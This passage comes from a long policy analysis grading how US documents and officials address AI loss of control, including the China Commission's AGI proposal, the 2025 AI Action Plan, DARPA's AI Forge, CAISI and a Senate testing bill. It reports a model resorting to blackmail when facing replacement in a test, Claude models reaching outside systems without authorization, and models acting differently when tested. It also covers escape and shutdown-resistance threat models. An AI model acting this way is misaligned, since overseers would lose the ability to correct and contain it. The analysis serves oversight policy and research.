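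Asked about regulation, the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, said he thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules in this field. He said he would be more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead.

### A bomb that does not act on its own

The Manhattan Project analogy conveys size and urgency well but is a worse guide to what the program would produce. An atomic bomb has no goals, and it stays in its bunker until someone decides to use it. Ball also doubted the comparison, arguing that AGI might turn out to be more like electricity or the computer, which armies use for nearly everything, and that a Manhattan Project for electricity would be an odd idea.

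Yet the bomb's designers did have to consider a disaster that no government could have stopped. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread and might burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen. In a fuller report in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that favored ignition, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out.

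The equivalent for AGI would have to show, before anyone ran the system at full strength, that the system could not end up beyond everyone's control. Loss of control requires all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions (ability, tendency and opportunity), so ruling out one of them with a good margin would be enough.

The Commission defines AGI as a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Those tasks include breaking into computers, persuading people and finding weaknesses in a plan to contain the system. Its developers therefore could not make the easiest safety argument, that it lacks the ability to escape their control. They could try to deny it the opportunity, for example by running it on isolated machines and letting very few people talk to it. But a government that has spent heavily to get AGI before China will want to use it, and each use gives the system an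 opportunity to escape.

That leaves the tendency, for which the comparison with 1942 is discouraging. Bethe could work from equations that applied to all nitrogen. Developers have no equation that predicts what a trained model will do in a situation it has never encountered, so they must rely on tests. But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently as a result.

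Even good physicists can miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The world survived this mistake because the explosion was still limited, but a comparable mistake by Bethe about the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

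For now, a realistic substitute for Bethe's calculation would be a set of rules that the government writes before the program starts. The rules would specify which test results stop the work, who outside the program runs the tests, and what happens if the testers cannot tell whether a system is safe. This is much weaker than a proof, but if the Commission had asked for such rules in one sentence, its grade would have risen from "absent" to "acted on".

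A defender of the Commission could reply that scientists on an AGI project would presumably consider loss of control without being told to, as scientists on the Manhattan Project did with the risk to the atmosphere. Many people at the leading AI companies already worry about loss of control, which lends this reply some support. But Teller's colleagues could settle their question with a calculation and continue working. If the AGI scientists could not settle theirs, they would need someone with the authority to halt a national race, and the Commission did not propose giving anyone that authority.

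The Manhattan Project is also a warning about races, because a crash program can continue after the reason for it is gone, and the lead it produces can be short. The United States began the project largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team found that the German program was far behind, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The Soviet Union, which had not been the original rival, tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs.

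### From AGI to quantum computers and the Genesis Mission

A year later, AGI was no longer the Commission's headline proposal. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a plan to combine several offices that handle export controls and sanctions. Its big technology initiative was now quantum computing, under a recommendation labeled "Quantum First" in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025). The Commission still argued for the advantage of being first, and AI was still part of that argument. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its claim that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", where "control" again means one country's power over others.

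On 24 November 2025, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable in "urgency and ambition". The Energy Department, which leads the mission, inherited the laboratories that built the atomic bomb. Trump told the department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. He did not order it to acquire AGI. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one of them.

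The Genesis Mission is thus much more modest than the project the Commission had in mind. Its products are tools for particular sciences, and it can succeed without outperforming every human mind. Its safeguards mostly address threats from people. The department must vet users, protect its data against intruders and enforce classification rules, which would help against spies and thieves. An agent that plans and runs experiments with little supervision raises a small version of the control problem, but a laboratory can probably manage it by limiting what equipment the agent can operate.

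The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* devoted a chapter to China's bid to control the AI "stack", from the silicon wafers used to make chips to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By then, Schriver and Kuiken had become the Commission's chair and vice chair.

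## Control as reliability: the 2025 AI Action Plan

Eight months after the Commission asked Congress to fund AGI, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Unlike the Commission, the AI Action Plan acknowledges that people do not really understand how advanced AI works. It calls for research on controlling advanced AI, mainly so that the armed forces and other agencies can use AI more.

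### Winning through adoption and exports

Three officials signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to win the AI race. The plan calls for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it puts at least as much weight on using them. According to the plan, the bottleneck is often "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organizations and in fields like health care, and American industry should develop a "try-first" culture. People who expected AGI within a few years would probably not have named slow adoption as the main obstacle.

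Winning abroad means that other countries build on American technology. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages, from chips to finished applications, and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank are to help close the deals. The offer is open to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify for free, because such models could become global standards.

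The Commission wanted the United States to acquire one particular thing before China did, so victory would come at a definite moment. The White House instead wants a position that the country has to keep defending, much like a company's market share. The plan's comparison with the space race fits the Commission's goal better, since that race had a definite goal of landing on the Moon.

This difference makes the plan's silence about AGI easier to excuse. A country could win the contest for the largest ecosystem by selling enough AI no more capable than the models of 2025. But the AI Action Plan also called for research into "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI" and for removing rules that slow down American developers. Several of those developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were openly trying to build AGI, so the White House was helping them get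 there faster whether or not it had AGI in mind.

Success in exports would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If the model runs in the data centers of thirty foreign governments, all of them have to cooperate to shut it down. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* notes that the plan's specific measures for open models mostly give academics access to computing power, and that academics are unlikely to build the most capable systems. This reduces the concern about open models, at least for the measures in the plan itself.

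### Three senses of "control"

The drafters used the word "control" for several different things.

| Sense | Who or what the government wants to control | Example in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control over exports | American and allied companies that sell abroad | New licensing rules for parts of chip-making machines |
| Control over a rival's access | Spies, smugglers and middlemen | Location checks on advanced chips; data centers that can withstand attacks by other states |
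| Control over a system's behavior | The AI itself | A research program on "AI control systems" |

The AI Action Plan gives export controls far more space than control over AI systems. It suggests punishing allies that sell China what American companies may not, using tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Because smugglers don't openly ship chips to China, the plan also recommends that officials explore whether features on the chips could reveal their location.

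Both kinds of control apply to people. They could keep China from obtaining a powerful model without making the model obey its American owners. They might help indirectly, because a larger lead would give American developers more time to be careful, but the Action Plan does not propose using the lead that way.

### Research so that the military can use AI

The plan deals with the behavior of AI systems in a section less than a page long, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Robustness, short for "adversarial robustness", is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to trick or sabotage it. The plan does not define "control".

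The AI Action Plan admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It says that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with this much. But the Plan concludes that unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense and in other work "where lives are at stake", and that with better science the United States could use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such work. The harm it considers is that the military would have to forgo a useful tool.

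They recommended three actions:

- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, should launch a program on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
- The government's next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan should make the same three subjects a priority.
- Several agencies and universities should organize a hackathon, in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

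"Use control" is an odd phrase here, because in nuclear weapons engineering it refers to the locks and codes that keep unauthorized people from setting off a bomb. If the drafters meant something similar, the participants would test whether unauthorized people could operate an AI system, rather than whether the system obeys its authorized users.

Research on reliability can also help with loss of control, but the two problems sometimes need different solutions. Aircraft engineers protect against a faulty sensor by fitting three and trusting the majority, since sensors rarely fail in the same way at the same moment. But three copies of one model might share an unwanted goal and fail together. A low error rate is also weak evidence of safety if a system behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

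Success could even increase the danger, because a military that trusts its AI will give it more opportunities, and Bengio and colleagues consider opportunity one of the conditions for loss of control. The Action Plan calls for this to happen quickly. Once the Pentagon has automated a workflow, it should "strive to permanently transition that workflow to the AI-based implementation". The plan does not tell the Pentagon to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. Without such staff, repeated transitions could add up to a passive loss of control, though the stakes would be low for most back-office work.

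The plan also makes demands that are hard to reconcile with its admission that AI is poorly understood. In the introduction, the three officials want AI systems to "be designed to pursue objective truth", and the plan would have the government buy only from developers who keep their models free of ideological bias. Both demands assume that developers can choose what their models pursue. If experts often cannot explain a specific output, even a well-intentioned developer may be unable to promise this.

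### Malicious behavior by other countries' AI

Near the end of the plan, a section on the risks of frontier models says that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks to national security in areas such as cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities." In all of these areas, a person would likely cause the harm. For example, a terrorist could ask a model how to make a virus more contagious, or a hacker could exploit a flaw in a model that runs a port.

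The 2025 AI Action Plan argues for testing American models because the United States is ahead, so the dangers in its models show what its adversaries will soon have. This is sensible, but it treats a dangerous American model chiefly as a sign that China will soon have one too. A model that its own developer could not control would be an emergency in the United States even before any adversary had a similar model.

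CAISI leads both of the main tests in this section. It is to test frontier models with their developers and with experts on weapons and cyberattacks. When it tests adversaries' models used in the United States, it is also to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider into a system or makes the system misbehave in response to a signal.

Biden's memorandum had also ordered tests for "malicious behavior", but mainly in American models. The Action Plan calls for looking for it in foreign AI. A well-meaning American company can also end up with a model that has learned the wrong goal, so malicious developers are not the only possible source of such behavior.

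The words "such as" leave the plan's list open, so CAISI would not need a new mandate to test American models for signs that they might escape control. A good director might have run such tests, but the next director could just as easily drop them.

### What a loss-of-control clause would have looked like

The section on frontier models would have needed very little extra text. These two additions are invented:

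- To the sentence about risks: "and of AI systems that evade the control of their own developers".
- To the list of actions: "Led by CAISI, evaluate whether American frontier AI systems can evade monitoring, copy themselves to outside computers or resist shutdown, and report the results to the National Security Council before release."

The first addition would have raised the plan's grade to "acknowledged", and both together would have raised it to "acted on" without delaying any data centers.

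When the White House invited public comment before writing the plan, it received more demanding wording than it used. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked in its submission for a moratorium on "future AI systems with the potential to escape human control". The request came under a heading, clearly written for its audience, about protecting the presidency "from power loss to an out-of-control AI". A White House that wanted to build faster was never likely to accept a moratorium, but it could have adopted the description of the risk without the remedy.

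The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar point in a friendlier submission. It listed three reasons the plan mattered: competition with China, barriers to AI adoption, and the unique nature of AGI, which it thought would bring its own risks to public safety and national security. The Action Plan covers the first two at length and omits the third.

### The introduction and the grade

The copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in the AGORA policy database omits the introduction. A reader who grades the plan from that copy will miss its broadest sentence about risk, in which the three officials promise to prevent misuse and theft and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

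The officials' sentence does not specifically mention loss of control. "Risks from AI" is broad enough to include it, but also broad enough to include new kinds of tax fraud. "Unforeseen" is a poor description of loss of control, because people had foreseen it, and at least one of them had written to the White House about it that spring. The officials call for "constant vigilance", but their sentence does not make anyone responsible for the monitoring.

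The plan's grade is therefore "translated". It identifies a real technical cause of loss of control, that nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will do, but presents it as an obstacle to using AI. The section on emergencies does the same. It calls for the government to be ready "if systems fail", which seems to refer to a breakdown that interrupts a public service. Responders need spare parts and a backup for that kind of failure, but they would need some way to stop an AI that resisted them.

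The AI Action Plan discusses how AI systems behave and how little people understand that behavior, so it would be too harsh to call the issue of control "absent" from it. To address the inner workings of AI, the plan proposes research and a hackathon. Its biosecurity section is stricter. It would require every institution that receives federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and it calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on promises.

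### Safety under another name, or a gap?

The plan pleasantly surprised several readers who care about AI safety. It does not use the phrase "AI safety", and Vance had said in Paris that he was not there to talk about the subject. But the law firm Steptoe, which titled part of its analysis "AI Safety By Another Name?", noted that the plan covers interpretability, control, model evaluation and weapons risks, all familiar topics in that field. Steptoe also cited the sentence on unforeseen risks. It concluded that the administration was worried about a range of safety issues, though most of the measures were voluntary.

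*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law and AI, lists tests of frontier models first, research on interpretability and control second, and government preparation for AI emergencies sixth. The Center for AI Safety found "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" in the plan and named eight sections that it thought would help.

Most of those eight sections, however, have little to do with loss of control. They cover cybersecurity, chip exports, DNA screening and other defenses against human adversaries. The main exceptions are the section on interpretability and control and parts of the two on evaluations. "AI safety" is a much broader term than loss of control, so the plan can be good for AI safety and still contain almost nothing about loss of control.

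The critics often relied on the same section as the admirers. In an opinion piece for Insurance Journal, *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence*, Vitkowsky (2025) quotes the section's whole opening paragraph and calls it "commendable as far as it goes, which is not nearly far enough". Vitkowsky expects AI to become harder to understand as it becomes more capable, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It beat programs that had studied human games, often with moves that people had rarely considered. AlphaGo Zero is a good example of an AI that is both superhuman and hard to follow, but it is weaker evidence of loss-of-control risk, since it only ever played to win at Go, as its developers wanted.

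Vitkowsky also cites a paper that Google published in April 2025, three months before the plan. The paper describes misalignment as an AI pursuing goals and taking actions that it knows its developer did not intend. The plan's drafters could therefore have taken a description of the problem from one of the companies they hoped would win the race, without relying on campaigners.

Some of the critics liked the rest of the plan, so their objection can't be put down to a dislike of racing. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (2025) agreed that the United States should push ahead and deal with harms as they emerge. But the article also called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and raised the worry that machines could outthink their creators and act against their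 wishes. A contributor to Fox News called the plan's optimism "well-founded – but incomplete" for much the same reason.

A second AEI article, *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch*, accepts that the drafters saw the problem of opaque models but describes the DARPA partnership as "a start" that lacks urgency and scale. It also reports that roughly a third of all the plan's recommended actions have no lead agency and that the plan gives no timelines.

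Martin and Kelly (2025), both law professors, make the most serious accusation in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*. They argue that by encouraging competition between countries and removing rules, the plan worsens "the biggest risk of all", which is that AGI emerges before its developers are fully prepared to contain it. A loss-of-control clause would not have satisfied them, because the White House could have added one and still raced just as hard.

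*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), disagrees with one group of critics. It welcomes the absence of AGI from the plan because the term has no clear definition and distracts from practical questions. The Commission's muddled definition of AGI supports this view. But the plan's drafters could have written about control without mentioning AGI. For example, whether a model can copy itself to an outside computer is a practical question that doesn't require a definition of the term.

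The plan's admirers and critics disagree less than their headlines suggest. Bullock said that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, otherwise encouraging, warned that companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models and that the research might be "little more than lip service". The research could be useful, as the admirers said, but the critics were right about what the drafters left out. Because of that omission, each agency had to decide for itself whether loss of control was part of its job.

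### What DARPA did with the research program

DARPA decided that it was, at least in part. It runs its program, AI Forge, with NSF and CAISI. In January 2026, they met with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to take part, lists 15 of them, five each for interpretability, control and robustness.

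The chapter on control is subtitled "Ensuring Reliable Performance", which resembles the Action Plan's language. But DARPA then defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and describes keeping increasingly capable and autonomous systems controllable as a "critical technical and national security challenge". It wants the research to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

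Some of the problems closely resemble the concerns of people who fear loss of control. DARPA asks universities to design sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, and to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its goals have drifted from those of its operators. It gives the example of an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". DARPA also wants tests for deception and ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

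DARPA's guide earns "acted on" on the four-grade scale because it describes AI systems that humans might fail to control and an agency is organizing research on them. A stricter reader could object that DARPA never describes a system that nobody anywhere can stop, and that its examples mostly involve a mission that goes wrong. DARPA also wants sandboxes that guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", which may not always be possible. It holds that the military benefits of AI that keeps learning after deployment outweigh the risks. Such a system could change after passing its tests, but DARPA concentrates on the risk of an enemy feeding it bad data.

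DARPA says it drew on conversations with the Action Plan's drafters. This somewhat supports Steptoe's reading, since the drafters may have been more worried about control than they let on in print. DARPA's staff or the AI companies could also have added these ideas later. Either way, the plan's own grade does not change, because other agencies had only the published text to go by.

Progress after that was slow. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their expertise, according to its *AI Forge* program page, and NSF expected to open a forum for the participants in summer 2026. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page listed 129 institutions participating in the forum but no open challenges, active projects or published results. A year after the Action Plan, its main action on control had produced a careful list of problems and a large group of people who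 might work on them.

The list has continued to develop, and GovSignals had put an agenda for a second cycle online by October 2026. Its control chapter covers whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as AI becomes more capable. One of the chapter's three topics is the control of autonomous research and development, which could include recursive self-improvement or be limited to robots in a chemistry laboratory.

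According to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultant's summary, universities are expected to share their inventions with the other participants, preferably under open-source licenses. Chinese developers could then use the results too. This is a drawback for someone who sees reliability as a military advantage but a benefit for someone who fears loss of control, because a Chinese system that escaped control would also threaten Americans.

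### CAISI, the research plan and the hackathon

CAISI kept closer to the text of the plan. The types of evaluation that NIST (2026), its parent institute, listed in March 2026 were:

- general ability in programming, reasoning and mathematics
- possible misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons
- Chinese models, such as those of DeepSeek
- how well AI agents resist attacks by outsiders

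None of these directly tests whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. The first two might give some warning, because a model that is very good at programming and hacking has some of the skills it would need to escape. The fourth, which sounds closest, is about an agent that a hacker takes over, so somebody would still be in control.

The plan also depends on CAISI for much other work, including security standards for data centers, help with AI emergencies and a share of the DARPA program. By November 2026, CAISI was poorly equipped for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had been renamed the Center for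 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader.

The center had also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Outsiders could not check whether the center had started testing for loss of control.

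The research plan and the hackathon are harder to track because the Action Plan sets no deadline for either. It puts the White House science office in charge of the research plan. DARPA's June 2026 guide does not name the research plan among the sources of its research problems, which suggests that the plan had not yet had much influence on this work. For the hackathon, the Action Plan lists four federal departments and agencies, CAISI and unnamed "academic partners" that "should coordinate", but puts none of them in charge.

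## Why the documents say so little: explanations tested against what officials and legislators said

The Action Plan would read the same whether the White House thought loss of control was a fantasy or worried about it and preferred not to say so. But the people behind American AI policy sometimes said more in speeches, interviews, online posts and questions to witnesses than in the official documents.

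### Four explanations and what each predicts

Someone might leave loss of control out of an AI strategy for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | What the drafters think | What they would say or do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | AI will not escape human control. | They would call the fear mistaken whenever somebody raised it. |
| Distance | It might, but not for a long time. | They would point to slow progress, and change their tone if progress sped up. |
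| Delegation | Preventing it is the companies' job. | They would praise self-policing and resist mandates, even after accidents. |
| Euphemism | The risk is serious, but naming it is politically costly. | They would be franker in other settings, and their agencies would do more than reliability requires. |

The explanations can overlap. For example, an official who thinks the danger is decades away may therefore be willing to leave it to companies for now.

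Public statements are also imperfect evidence of belief. An official who wants fewer rules has a reason to play down the danger, whatever they privately think. A remark that makes the official's own policy harder to defend is therefore better evidence of what they believe than one that supports it.

### Vance in Paris and Rome

Vance's speech to the Paris summit in February 2025 was mainly about priorities. He complained that people at such conferences are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). In the speech's best-known line, which opens The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI for anyone. In his view, power plants and chip factories would.

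Vance did not argue that people will be able to control advanced AI. His nearest remark, that AI "will never replace human beings", was about jobs. All Global News' *JD Vance on AI* also quotes his suspicion of any "massive incumbent" that asks for safety regulations, since the rules might serve the company better than the public. That worry is reasonable, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit. His suspicion also fits poorly with delegation, because someone who distrusts the largest AI companies would not normally want them to police themselves. Toward the end of the speech, Vance acknowledged that safety concerns matter, then returned to innovation.

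The administration changed the subject deliberately. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Between Vance's effort and these remarks, Kratsios signed the introduction to the Action Plan, so at least one signatory saw safety as a topic the administration had chosen to move away from. This makes it less likely that the White House never thought about the subject.

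Vance was more forthcoming in May 2025, when *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome. According to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he had read "AI 2027", a forecast whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been Douthat's previous guest. In the forecast, an American race with China leads to superintelligence and, in one of its two endings, to human extinction.

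Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". Vance answered that he did not know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

If the documents say little because officials did not believe in the risk, we would expect Vance to have rejected the premise, and he had an easy opportunity to do so. Instead he accepted the hypothetical and admitted that the government might be unable to respond to it. That admission is good evidence against disbelief because it was awkward for a vice president whose administration published a plan for winning the race two months later. It is still only one answer, to the last question on the subject, and Vance may have accepted the hypothetical out of politeness without thinking it likely.

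None of the four explanations fits this answer well. Vance seems to have thought that AI could get out of control but that falling behind China might be worse. Officials who reason this way have a motive to leave loss of control out of a plan, because readers would ask what the government would do about it, and the honest answer would be "I don't know".

Vance's answer divided people who fear loss of control. Some were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause, since policymakers in Washington usually ask only how to beat China to a new technology. Others thought that policymakers given a choice between pausing and beating China would always choose to beat China.

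The view that loss of control is far off explains some of what Vance said in the rest of the interview. He agreed that he expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, and gave the example of bank tellers, who did not disappear when cash machines arrived. Douthat brought up AI getting out of control, while Vance himself raised worries about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, insecure bank accounts, and attacks on communications in space. He thought the loss of cybersecurity could come "very soon".

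Vance also said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it. This is a kind of delegation, but to the Catholic Church rather than to the companies.

### Sacks on failed predictions of doom

David Sacks, who also signed the Action Plan's introduction, rejected the fear much more openly. On 9 August 2025, seventeen days after the plan came out, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that no single model was likely to dominate. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced the whole post approvingly.

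Sacks argued that predictions of doom assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". But in 2025 the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things. He concluded that the prediction had failed.

This was decent evidence that no model had pulled far ahead of the rest by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. If five companies built one within a few months of each other, their benchmark scores might stay close throughout, and people would have five systems to control instead of one. Similar scores also do not show how fast all the companies are advancing.

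Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power between various human/AI fusions". Such a balance would protect people if each AI kept acting in its human partners' interests, but the dispute is over whether AIs would do so.

Sacks made a more relevant claim elsewhere in the post, writing that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals. People had to prompt them heavily and check their work. If that remained true, an active loss of control would be hard to imagine. But a model can pick up an unintended goal in training without ever choosing one, and people soon began to supervise models less closely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that by September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models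 reached outside companies' systems without authorization. These incidents show that a person was not checking every step, though not that the models had goals of their own.

The post presents AGI as both doubtful and distant. Sacks called both AGI and predictions of mass unemployment overhyped, but also said of the AI race that "this could change". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, used similar terms that month to dismiss the idea that AGI was imminent. Neither explained why people would be able to control AGI once it arrived.

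Sacks feared a different loss of control. He thought the "most likely dystopian outcome" was that corporations and the state would combine their power to censor and control people, with a small group controlling the AI and everyone else suffering. Competition between companies is a sensible protection against such a group, but it could make a dangerous model harder to contain because each company would have less time to be careful.

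Sacks later talked more about the motives of people who warn about AI. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a post in which he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar network funded by a few wealthy donors. In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

An official who believed that pessimism could lose the race would expect a plan that named loss of control to weaken the country. They would leave the risk out however likely they thought it was. The omission from the plan is therefore not extra evidence that Sacks disbelieved in the risk, although disbelief best fits his public statements.

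### The Action Plan's main drafter

Dean Ball, who had criticized the Commission's AGI proposal in 2024, later became the plan's main staff writer during five months at the White House, according to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. On its podcast, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. The host, Rob Wiblin, summarized Ball's position as taking superintelligence seriously but not considering "rogue AI" the main concern.

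Ball doubts that a superintelligence would be godlike and able to do anything at once. Ball worries more about problems that emerge from how society uses AI and about an erosion of control, which sounds closer to a passive loss than to a system that breaks out. Ball thinks most proposals for governing AI are premature, because heavy regulation could lock in bad choices, and prefers several layers of technical defense and private governance.

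Ball, the plan's main drafter, considered superintelligence very likely, but the plan never mentions it. Disbelief therefore cannot explain Ball's part in the omission. A distant timeline doesn't explain it well either, because 20 years is shorter than the working life of many power plants the plan would help build. Delegation is a better explanation, because Ball wants private bodies to do much of the governing. The plan's section on interpretability and control would also count as one of Ball's technical defenses.

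Ball is less likely to have been using euphemisms for rogue AI, because people do not usually need to disguise a danger that they rank below others. The best evidence for euphemism is still DARPA's research agenda, which drew on conversations with the plan's drafters and is more explicit about control than the plan.

The wording may also have been a compromise. Ball expected superintelligence, while Sacks thought AGI was overhyped. Both could support research that makes AI more reliable, as long as the text did not specify what kind of future AI the research was for. This would account for a section that says experts cannot explain how frontier models work but draws only military conclusions from that. This explanation is a guess, but it does not assume that anyone at the White House hid their beliefs.

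Ball's stated views may differ from what Ball argued for inside the White House. A staff drafter writes for superiors, who can delete a paragraph without explaining why. Ball has also announced a move to OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which included a one-year retrospective on the plan. Anything Ball says about the plan from now on comes from an employee of a company the plan affects.

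### The House hearing of June 2025

Some members of Congress were much more direct. On 25 June 2025, four weeks before the Action Plan came out, the House select committee on China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a scene from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

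Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, then asked whether a "loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The Commission had not asked this question.

Two of the witnesses took such risks seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected extremely powerful systems by the end of 2026. Anthropic had recently reported that one of its models, in a test built on a fictional scenario, sometimes resorted to blackmail when it was about to be replaced. Clark told the committee that nobody would want a system like that to design its own successor. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, wanted the government to promote American AI and protect it from China, but also to prepare for superintelligence that people might not control.

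Neither witness was neutral. Clark's company sells AI and benefits from a reputation for safety, and Beall's group lobbies on this issue. The committee also chose its witnesses, so the hearing is weak evidence of what most members believed.

A member of Congress could say "loss of control" in public, at a meeting about beating China, without any obvious political penalty. That weakens the explanation that Congress was using euphemisms for the risk. The White House may have been different. Vice President Vance had publicly mocked "hand-wringing about safety", so an official who used the phrase afterward risked sounding like the people Vance had mocked.

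### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Two years earlier, they had led the Senate hearing where Bengio warned about loss of control.

Their bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

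The senators' bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any one of several situations. Besides the broad wording that Stix and colleagues criticized, the definition covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" and one that pursues goals other than those its designers intended. These are close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence partly by whether a system could change itself in ways that get around human control.

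As written, the bill clearly counts as "acted on". Hawley and Blumenthal named the risk, defined it, and gave an agency a test and a way to keep a model off the market. The bill would not necessarily stop a developer from training a dangerous model or using it internally, because the penalty for refusing to take part applies to deployment. A model could escape from the company's servers before anyone deployed it.

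The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Other lawmakers have since gone further, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who proposed banning superintelligence outright.

### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

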